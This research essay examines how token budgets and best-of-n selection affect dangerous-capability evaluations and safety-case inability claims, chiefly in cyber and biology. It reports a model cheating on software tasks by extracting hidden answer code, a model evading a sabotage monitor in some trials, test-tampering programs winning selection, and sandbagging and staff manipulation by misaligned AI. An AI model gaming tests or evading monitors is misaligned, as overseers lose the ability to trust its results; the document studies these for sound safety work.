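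The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing some from Cybench, a public set of 40. Failure on the proxy can rule out the real attack even at larger budgets only if performance on the proxy improves at least as much as performance on the real attack as the budget grows. Otherwise the proxy score could level off while the real attack becomes feasible.

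Extra spending helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench rose with both dollars and tokens spent, though unevenly across models and tasks. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark in which agents investigate security logs, higher spending did not meaningfully improve results. Agents often spent the extra money on more log searches after missing the key clue.

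Models also differ in how much they gain from a larger budget on the same benchmark. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), simulations with much larger token limits barely raised one model's success rate on Cybench, even though it had hit its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. A developer therefore can't infer that a limit mattered just because the model reached it, or that a new model will level off where an old one did. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for security work, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

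To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how people of each skill level perform on the proxy tasks without the system. These human baselines have time limits too. In a biology test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, human participants were to spend no more than two to three hours designing RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens.

A short time limit for the humans makes the test stricter, because it lowers the score that the model has to stay below, while a short limit for the model makes the test more lenient by lowering the model's own score. When both limits are short, the test compares what the humans and the model can do in an afternoon, but the attackers in the cyber template have several weeks.

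The evaluation setup determines which kind of budget applies. The template allows fully automated tests, automated tests with a human helper, and trials where people use the system through a chat window. A trial participant works for some hours, whereas an attacker with technical skills could build an agent that runs day and night. Goemans and colleagues require separate tests of such agents when the agents may be more capable than a person using the system directly, but don't suggest how long to run them.

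The last premise concerns elicitation. At the most demanding standard, evaluators keep improving prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds until they see no spurious failures and their efforts "begin to yield diminishing returns". If they do all this at a limit of one million tokens, they learn that further improvements don't help much at that limit, but not what ten million tokens would add. The best scaffold may also change with the budget, since one that works well in short runs may let the model lose track of its work in long ones.

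### Inadequate effort or a separate problem

The template divides underelicitation, the failure to bring out what a model can do, into inadequate effort by the evaluators ("prosaic underelicitation") and sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues leave the claim that these cover all key sources "as an assumption unsupported by evidence". It is unclear where a failure belongs if the model is not sandbagging and has excellent prompts and tools, but runs out of tokens.

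The template's definitions suggest that testing with a smaller budget than the attacker's counts as inadequate effort. Prosaic underelicitation means doing less to elicit the model's abilities than the attacker in the risk model foreseeably could. Buying more tokens is about the most foreseeable thing an attacker could do, and it takes no skill. The definition of a "realistic setting" for the system also explicitly mentions the compute budget. On this view, evaluators who stop at $40 when the attacker has $1,000 have not tried hard enough, and the template already covers the mistake.

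The case for a separate source is that a developer could supply all the evidence of adequate effort that the template asks for without raising the token limit. That evidence includes published elicitation guidelines, audits, proof of fine-tuning, and monitoring of leaderboards for new techniques. The definition of state-of-the-art elicitation lists fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding as examples but leaves out inference compute. The remedies also differ, because more skilled evaluators can fix a bad prompt, but only a larger budget can fix a token limit that is too low. And a test that was adequate when the evaluators ran it can become inadequate when prices fall, even if nobody made a mistake.

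Under the definitions, a token shortfall counts as prosaic underelicitation. But a reviewer who checks only the listed evidence would miss it, so a developer using the template should add a separate claim about the budget, with its own evidence.

### Search, missing knowledge and physical work

How much a failed test shows about larger budgets depends on why the model failed. Suppose one of 10,000 places in a program contains a flaw, and checking each place takes 2,000 tokens. A two-million-token test covers 1,000 places and has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while 20 million tokens are enough to check them all. Failure at two million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that the model would fail at 20 million.

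Developing an exploit is partly this kind of search, because an attacker can run each version and see whether it works. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a limit of 300 turns. When automatic prompts told the model to keep trying each time it stopped early without full success, its average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. The turn limit was the same with and without these prompts, so the gain came from the model using turns it would otherwise have left unused.

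Missing knowledge is harder to overcome with more attempts. If a plan depends on an unpublished laboratory technique that the model can't derive or look up, a thousand attempts will produce only guesses, and nothing in the output will show which one is right. According to Anthropic, biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 reported a similar problem with ideas. The model tended to converge on the same design however they prompted it, so repeated attempts would add little.

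But a knowledge gap becomes a search problem once the model can check its guesses. A person who doesn't know a four-digit code can open the lock in at most 10,000 tries. In the RNA test, the model received measured sequences with no explanation of what the measurements meant, and it worked out enough from the data to score above the 90th percentile of human participants at predicting new ones. Before claiming that missing knowledge makes a model safe, a developer needs to show that attackers have no practical way to check its guesses.

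More inference compute can't speed up physical steps such as growing cells, but it can reduce how many are needed. If each laboratory trial takes two weeks and has a 5% chance of success, the average wait is 40 weeks. Better planning that raised the chance to 20% would cut the wait to ten weeks. A developer who relies on physical bottlenecks should therefore test how much the model's advice improves with a larger inference budget, and should count the attacker's money and time as well as tokens.

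### What would make the claim independent of budget

A claim that a model cannot do something has to hold for every compute or search budget if it doesn't specify one. Failed attempts alone can't establish this, since no number of them shows that the chance of success is exactly zero. The developer also needs to explain why more compute or search would not help.

Some reasons for thinking that a model cannot do something are close to conclusive. A model that lacks a random 128-bit key, and has no way to steal it or break the cipher, would need over 10^19 years to try every possibility at a trillion guesses per second. The conclusion holds for any compute budget anyone could have. It also depends on the claim being narrow, because a model that cannot guess the key might still get into the system another way.

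*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) offers a weaker kind of reason. It considers whether an AI system inside a company could manipulate staff into weakening its safeguards, and argues that a developer can claim inability if the model lacks prerequisites such as strategic planning or an understanding of what other people believe. More attempts wouldn't help a model that lacks one of these. But a test for strategic planning has its own token limit, and the paper also notes that model capabilities grow with inference compute, so the claim of inability still depends on the budget used in that test.

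*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* pairs its sample inability claim with evidence that training makes the system refuse in the tested scenarios. But refusals don't show inability, because a model can refuse to do something it is able to do, and repeated attempts or further training may get past the refusal.

### The defence from limited attackers

A developer could reply that this matters little in practice, because no attacker has an infinite budget and a safety case only has to cover attackers who exist. The template already requires elicitation that matches the attacker in each risk model. Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative thresholds, so that a model that performs somewhat better in the real world than in testing would still not be dangerous. Google uses a similar margin. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that the model reached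 Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level.

This is a good defence when the evaluators spend as much as the attacker could. A test that allows $1,000 of tokens, with a good scaffold and the kind of feedback the attacker would get, is much better evidence about an attacker with $1,000 than a $40 test with a margin added afterwards.

A margin between a model's score and the dangerous level protects against larger token budgets only if the score rises slowly as the budget grows. Suppose the margin is 15 percentage points. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 5 points, the model reaches the dangerous level after a thousandfold increase, but if each adds 15 points, it reaches that level after a single tenfold increase. A developer who hasn't measured how fast the score rises doesn't know which case applies.

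The defence also treats attackers one at a time. If 1,000 attackers each spend $1,000 and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. An attacker who finds a working exploit can also sell or publish it, so others can use it without paying for the search. Goemans and colleagues accept that their idea of uplift should account for more frequent and larger attacks, but leave this to future research.

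For some harms, a safety argument can't assume that the attacker has a small budget, because the threat is defined as a well-resourced one. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a "well-resourced team" could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model did not cross this threshold, but called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

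They also can't when the possible attacker is the model itself. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against the company without detection. A model used inside the company runs on the company's compute, so its budget is whatever its tasks allow. However, extra reasoning doesn't always make such a model more dangerous. Anthropic reports that in tests of hidden sabotage on LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 evaded the monitor in 22% of cases with thinking off and 13.9% with it on.

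### Inability claims in recent system cards

Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It also placed the model's cyber capabilities below the tier for fully autonomous operations with novel attack methods. The system card gives limits for many, but not all, of the tests behind these judgments.

| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Stated limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
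| RNA design | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens, 8 attempts | Above the 75th percentile of human participants |
| RNA design with earlier reports to learn from | 24 hours, 2 million tokens, 8 attempts | Better on every measure than without them |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | 24 hours, 2 million tokens, 8 attempts per condition | Passed the benchmark for notable capability |
| Biology planning exercise with human teams | 16 hours | Graders could not reliably tell specialists from generalists |
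| Expert red-teaming in biology and chemistry | No token or time limit | No expert rated the model as world-leading |
| ExploitBench | 300 turns, 5 trials per flaw in each condition | 222 full exploits in 410 runs |
| ExploitGym | 2 hours and 6 hours | More exploits than Mythos 5 |
| OSS-Fuzz | No token or time limit | Top score on 17 targets, from about 830 entry points |
| Firefox 147 | 5 trials per crash type, no token or time limit | 245 full exploits in 250 trials |

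The missing limits matter least where the model did well. Mythos 5.1 exploited Firefox in 98% of trials, so a larger budget could hardly change the conclusion. But on OSS-Fuzz, where the model must find and exploit new flaws in fully patched software, it failed to reach the top score on the vast majority of targets. Without a stated token limit, a reader can't tell how much effort went into those failures.

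In biology, the model mostly did well on the tests with precise limits, so these tests add little support to the claim of inability. Anthropic calls them "necessarily bounded". The second RNA condition gives some reason to expect that a larger budget would improve results, but the model received earlier reports along with the extra time and tokens, so their effects can't be separated.

The CB-2 conclusion rests mainly on the human testers, who found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, misreadings of the literature and badly calibrated protocols. Anthropic reports that better prompts and scaffolds reduced these problems, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This is the right kind of evidence for a claim meant to hold at larger budgets, because it suggests that the model lacks something more tokens won't supply. But the card doesn't quantify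 the effort, and a well-resourced team could be far more persistent, given that two million output tokens cost $80 at the prices of the later Mythos 5.2. The planning exercise also counts partly against the conclusion, since Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalist biologists using the model had largely made up for their lack of specialist knowledge.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes cost in its definition of the capability. A model can meet the threshold by replacing all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the human cost. A model that could do the job at 20 times the cost would fall short, but might qualify after a price cut, with no change to its weights.

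The independent evaluator METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days. It found that the model was especially strong where it got plentiful objective feedback, and below expert level where the work needed judgment. METR thought the model was likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic included these findings in the system card. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, and judged full automation of AI research unlikely but uncertain.

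## How measured capability changes with the token budget

Few of the token limits in system cards come with evidence of how a larger budget would have changed the results. Evaluators can get that evidence by giving a model far more tokens than usual and recording how many it has used when each run succeeds. A run that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure under any smaller cap and a success under any larger one, so one set of long runs gives the success rate at every budget up to the one used. This assumes that the model wouldn't have worked differently if it had known about a smaller cap.

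### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

In a study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular used private sets of hacking tasks to compare models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI allowed each run 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Larger budgets helped both the newer and older models, but the newer ones gained more and kept improving for longer as the budget grew. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

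Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If S(b) is the success rate at budget b, and g is the gain per doubling, then

S(b) ≈ S(b₀) + g · log₂(b/b₀).

AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so g is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the model would reach 35% at 100 million tokens and 48% at 500 million. The gains must eventually slow because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but AISI's measurements stopped at 50 million tokens and don't show when that happens.

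Equal gains per doubling also mean that each further point costs more than the last, but the runs are too cheap for this to be reassuring. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few close to $100. The cyber template discussed earlier gives its poorest attackers $1,000, enough for at least 16 of AISI's runs, or about 100 at the average cost. Evaluators have to spend more because they need many tasks and several repeats of each, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

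Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a $10 run works one time in 20, each success costs $200 on average. The cost per success is high under a very small token cap, because almost no runs succeed, and falls as the cap rises. It eventually rises again, when most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. To save money, an attacker would abandon each run near the cap with the lowest cost per success and start a new one. But the figure is an average over a set of tasks, so a target that is easier than average will cost less to break.

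AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The results also might not apply outside hacking.

### Mathematics, medicine, software and general knowledge

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model ran each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. All runs used the same scaffold and three simple ways to use more compute: larger token budgets, summaries of earlier turns when the text grew too long, and up to 999 answer submissions per run.

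Two of the five benchmarks were SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software engineering problems, and HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations that a grader scores against criteria written by physicians. McFadyen and colleagues also reused results from two of AISI's cyber tests. One was a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which ten models had attempted with up to 50 million tokens per run. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, which five models had attempted with up to 100 million.

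The table compares the largest token budget that other evaluators typically use with the one in the study. The last column converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in budget, assuming each doubling adds the same amount.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
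| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The raw gains from extra tokens are larger in mathematics and expert knowledge than in software and medicine. But the study raised the Terminal-Bench budget by only about 40%, and the gain per tenfold increase there is close to the rate for FrontierMath. The Terminal-Bench rate is rough because it extrapolates from such a small step. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement must have come below the budgets that evaluators already use. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing.

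Models also differ widely around these averages. For both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread that McFadyen and colleagues report is nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath set has twelve problems, so solving one more raises a model's score by more than eight percentage points.

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit. The experiment on feedback, in which models were told whether their answers were right, gives this some support. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, successful runs used slightly more submissions with feedback than without it. Feedback seems to have kept the models searching after wrong answers they would otherwise have settled on, rather than simply letting them stop sooner. On Terminal-Bench, feedback had no significant effect on eventual success, but the models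 got 90% of the gains from resubmission by the fifth submission with feedback, compared with the fourteenth without.

The flat results should be read in light of how the runs ended. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a separate model judged that three or more consecutive answers were equivalent. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended this way with tokens left over, so the 30-million-token cap on SWE-Bench Pro stopped few of them. The models may have been unable to produce new approaches, or a better scaffold might have improved their results, as automatic prompts to continue did for Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench. The first explanation is more likely, because McFadyen and colleagues had already prompted the models after each submission to refine the answer or try something quite different.

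### Time horizons

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In July 2026 AISI showed how much this measure depends on the token cap.

1. Each task in AISI's cyber suite has an estimated completion time for a skilled human.
2. AISI picks a token budget and counts a run as successful only if it succeeded within that budget.
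3. It fits a curve that relates the success rate to human time.
4. The horizon is the time at which the curve passes through 80%.

AISI then repeated the last three steps with other budgets. The horizon at the frontier was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model behind the frontier, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

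The budget also affected how fast the models seemed to be improving. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months. Over a year, horizons would grow about 6-fold at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one. AISI's earlier estimate covers a longer period than the comparison of slopes, so these figures only illustrate the effect of such a difference. A developer who used the slower trend to decide when new safeguards must be ready could be many months late.

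Caps have this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI took the fewest tokens any model used in a successful run. This number rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would need. A fixed cap therefore doesn't affect short tasks, but it ends runs on long tasks before the agent could finish. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

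That works out at 1.5 million tokens per human hour. At this rate, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would cover tasks of up to 1.7 hours, close to the two-hour horizon AISI measured at that budget. A budget of 50 million would cover 33 hours, but the measured horizon was only 14 hours. The rate is very rough because it comes from one task, but the comparison suggests that the 2.5-million-token cap was the main limit on the models, whereas at 50 million tokens their mistakes had begun to matter more.

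Scoring rules also affect a model's measured time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the horizon at about 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. This difference is larger than the one AISI found between its two token budgets. Anyone who bases a safety argument on a time horizon therefore needs to state both the token budget and the scoring rules.

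### More work and more search

A sceptic could say that much of this is trivial. An agent with too few tokens can't finish a task that involves reading thousands of files and breaking into a dozen machines, just as a person couldn't finish it in ten minutes. On this view, raising the token cap removes an artificial obstacle and doesn't show that the model gets cleverer the longer it runs.

A capability curve can rise because a larger token budget lets the model finish a long task or because it allows more tries. Suppose one task requires 20 million tokens of work, which the model does reliably. The model will always fail with 2.5 million tokens and nearly always succeed with 25 million, and 250 million will add nothing. Suppose another task requires a lucky guess, and each try uses a million tokens and succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of success is then about 10% with 2.5 million tokens,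 72% with 25 million and almost 100% with 250 million.

A benchmark mixes tasks of both kinds. If the token requirements of its tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget makes the same number of additional tasks solvable. The average score then rises smoothly, as AISI observed, even if performance on each task switches abruptly from failure to success.

The reason a larger budget worked doesn't matter to an attacker, but it matters a great deal to a developer trying to extend a test result to larger budgets. When a task mainly requires a certain amount of work, repeated failures at several times that amount are good evidence that the model can't do it, whereas failed searches are much weaker evidence.

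Comparing one long run with several short runs on the same total budget gives some idea of whether a task depends more on sustained work or on search. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs started to beat one long run at a total budget of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. By this measure, the software tasks depend more on sustained work, and less on search, than the exam questions do.

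AISI takes the results for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens as a sign that the required work sets a minimum number of tokens. This is plausible but not conclusive. Models succeed less often on long tasks, and the lowest token count among a few successful runs tends to be higher than among many. Part of the apparent minimum could come from this, or from search that all the successful runs had to do.

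McFadyen and colleagues also found that the advantage of splitting a budget across several runs was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on Terminal-Bench. Caps on the length of a run, such as OpenAI's 50 turns for GPT-5, are therefore more of a problem than they used to be, because an evaluator can't make up for a short cap by adding runs if the model does its best work late in a long one.

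### What a plateau shows

A developer who finds that the curve has gone flat has the best available evidence that a larger budget wouldn't help. Deciding whether it has gone flat is harder than it sounds. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap, and express the difference as a rate:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

The paper classes a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak growth. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six on Terminal-Bench at 10 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

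The threshold is strict, equivalent to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. Each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 runs, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and counts as continued growth. On the capture-the-flag tasks, two late successes in 355 runs are enough. A "flat" verdict can also rest on weak evidence, because 60 runs without a late success are compatible with a late-success chance of up to 5% per run.

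A plateau must also be at a low level of performance to support an inability argument. On The Last Ones, two of the five models levelled off before the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck at a low level, which would support such an argument, whereas Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the attack.

Even a plateau applies only to one way of using the budget. HealthBench scores stayed flat when a single run used more tokens, but when McFadyen and colleagues split 10 million tokens into ten runs and kept the best answer, the share of conversations scoring above the median rose from 50% to 78%. The grader picked that answer, and a user without the physicians' criteria might not be able to. Still, a developer who had looked only at long runs would have concluded that the budget made no difference.

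Some evidence supports the view that extra tokens are often wasted. McFadyen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which longer runs made performance worse. In its March study, AISI noted that METR's results on software engineering suggest that gains at high budgets may not extend to all such tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in each SWE-Bench Pro run, the results didn't change, because the models reached correct answers and stayed with them. A developer could reasonably argue that 16 million tokens are enough to test for this kind of software work. That argument wouldn't apply to hacking, where all ten models were still improving at three times that budget.

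### New models and larger budgets

Measured capability can rise because the model is better or because the token budget is larger, and evaluators often change both at once. McFadyen and colleagues separated the two by running successive models under the same conditions. They divided the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens those successes take.

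Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The largest gains were on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four and showed no significant change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Efficiency comparisons can be unfair to newer models, which solve harder tasks that take more tokens, but the pattern held when the researchers looked only at tasks every model could solve.

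Gains in reach, reliability and efficiency weaken safety arguments in different ways. Greater reach means that models can do tasks they previously couldn't, so old findings of inability no longer apply. Better reliability reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. If the success rate rises from 10% to 50%, the average falls from ten attempts to two. Better efficiency means that a known capability needs a smaller budget. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

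Results published model by model rarely allow such a clean separation. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, says that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 37% of such comparisons. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no efficiency gain from a new model, with each success by GPT-5.6 Sol costing about the same as one by GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

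Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. AISI deliberately put a weak route into The Last Ones for attackers to find, but didn't put one into Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

The newer models may not explain the whole difference. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Without a curve showing how that model's capability changes with its budget, nobody can say how much of the difference a larger budget would have closed.

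The two Astra models are easier to compare, because every finished run of both models succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. It was more efficient on this network but had no room to improve in reach or reliability.

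If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have succeeded, but at most five of GPT-6 Astra's 11. The newer model would have seemed able to break in more often, even though the older one could do it every time if given longer.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and no security staff watching the network. Thesis9 reports that a configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. These conditions made the attack easier than a real one, so attacking a defended company could cost more than it did in these tests. They don't explain the difference between the two Astra models, unless the error helped one more than the other.

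### Tested budgets and real ones

Readers often can't tell how a published score relates to the budgets people use in practice. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on their five main benchmarks, including system cards, company announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit, 47 did not state a time limit and 57 did not state a cost limit.

When evaluators state a budget, it tends to look small compared with what a determined user can spend. AISI's most expensive run in March cost less than $60. A $60 limit would have covered GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy, which cost about $50, but at least half of the runs by each Astra model would have failed. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI notes that one recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could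 not.

Developers can use much larger token budgets than evaluators do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours. At the rate McFadyen and colleagues used for Terminal-Bench, 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours, that would be about two trillion tokens, or about 39,000 times the budget of a single run in AISI's March study.

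The true total could be several times higher or lower, since mathematical agents may use tokens at a very different rate. At the highest cost per run in AISI's study, two trillion tokens would cost a little over $2 million. A criminal working alone couldn't pay for that, but the moderately resourced state in the cyber template, with $10 million per operation, could. No evaluator has published a capability curve for a dangerous task that extends anywhere near this budget. A developer whose safety argument has to cover such an attacker must either extrapolate across four or more orders of magnitude or rely on something other than the model's failures in tests.

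## Best-of-n selection and arguments from good behaviour

Arguments that a model is trustworthy usually rest on how it behaves when testers sample it once per prompt. Suppose a developer samples three million replies, finds no dangerous one, and concludes with 95% confidence that at most one reply in a million is dangerous. A company that builds a product on the model may instead use best-of-n selection with n = 1,000, which means drawing 1,000 replies for each request, scoring them with a second program, and showing the customer only the highest-scoring one.

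A jailbreaker keeps trying until a dangerous reply appears, whereas nobody in this arrangement wants one. But the customer still receives a dangerous reply if one of the 1,000 is dangerous and scores highest, which can happen even without a jailbreaker. If the score is learned from customer ratings, confident medical advice may score higher than a correct suggestion to see a doctor. If the score is based on software tests, a program that tampers with the tests gets full marks.

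### The factor-of-n bound

Best-of-n selection raises the probability of any output by at most a factor of n, whatever the scoring rule. Selection can return a particular bad output only if at least one of the n draws produced it. If a single draw produces it with probability p, the chance of that is at most np. The same bound holds for a class of bad outputs if p is their combined probability. At n = 1,000, a probability of one in a million becomes at most one in a thousand.

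Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the output in question, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Selection returns the output when all n draws score no higher than it but not all score lower:

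P(selected) = F^n − (F⁻)^n.

Since F − F⁻ = p, this factorises into

p × [F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1)].

The bracket has n terms, none above 1, which gives the bound of np again. For a rare output the terms are nearly equal, so selection multiplies its probability by about n·F^(n−1). At n = 1,000 that factor is 1,000 for an output that beats everything else, 368 for one that beats 99.9% of draws, and 0.04 for one that beats 99%. Selection at this n makes a rare output more likely only if it scores in roughly the top 0.7%. A developer therefore learns little about the risk from finding that harmful outputs score badly on average, because the few that score extremely well determine it.

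Under the bound, a single-sample test also covers fewer requests as n grows. If p is one in a million and the acceptable total risk is 1%, the test covers 10,000 requests answered with single draws, but only ten at n = 1,000.

Testing the model and the selection step together avoids this worst-case reasoning. To show with 95% confidence that at most one selected reply in a thousand is dangerous, testers need 3,000 selected replies with no failure. With n = 1,000, producing them takes three million draws, as many as the original test, but the testers have to judge only the 3,000 selected replies. The result holds only for the scoring rule and the n used in the test.

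### Quantilizers and what the base model must provide

Researchers studied a similar bound before language models were widely used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor on agents that optimise only to a limited extent. Its example is an agent told to make money on the stock market, which does so without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, published in 2016, is the quantilizer. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q of a base distribution, which might describe what people normally do.

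Restricting the choice to the top share q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so the expected harm from the agent's side effects is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. With q = 1/1,000, this is the same limit as for best-of-n selection at n = 1,000. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action in the top 0.1% by 1,000, but best-of-n selection reaches that factor only at the very top, and 37% of the time it returns an action from outside the top 0.1%.

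Both bounds are useful only if bad outputs are already rare in the base model. *When to use quantilization* justifies a similar assumption by arguing that people may forget some failures when they write a reward function, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. Bad outputs are not always rare in language models. Angell and colleagues found a paraphrased request to which Phi-4 gave a harmful reply 19% of the time, and at that rate the bound exceeds 100% once n reaches six. The base model must also run with the same prompts, tools and sampling settings as in the test.

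The bounds apply to one decision at a time. If an agent takes the best of n options at each of T steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to n^T times more likely. With ten options at each of five steps, that is a factor of 100,000. The probability of a harm that needs only one bad step grows less, staying below nTp, where p is the highest chance of sampling that step at any point. Single-sample evidence is therefore weakest for long agent runs, at least for harms that take several coordinated steps.

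### Divergence from the base model

Developers often describe the effect of selection with a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection made them. The usual formula for best-of-n selection is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n selection multiplies an output's probability density by n·F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower. Over selected outputs, ln F averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the factor averages ln n − (n − 1)/n. This average is 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

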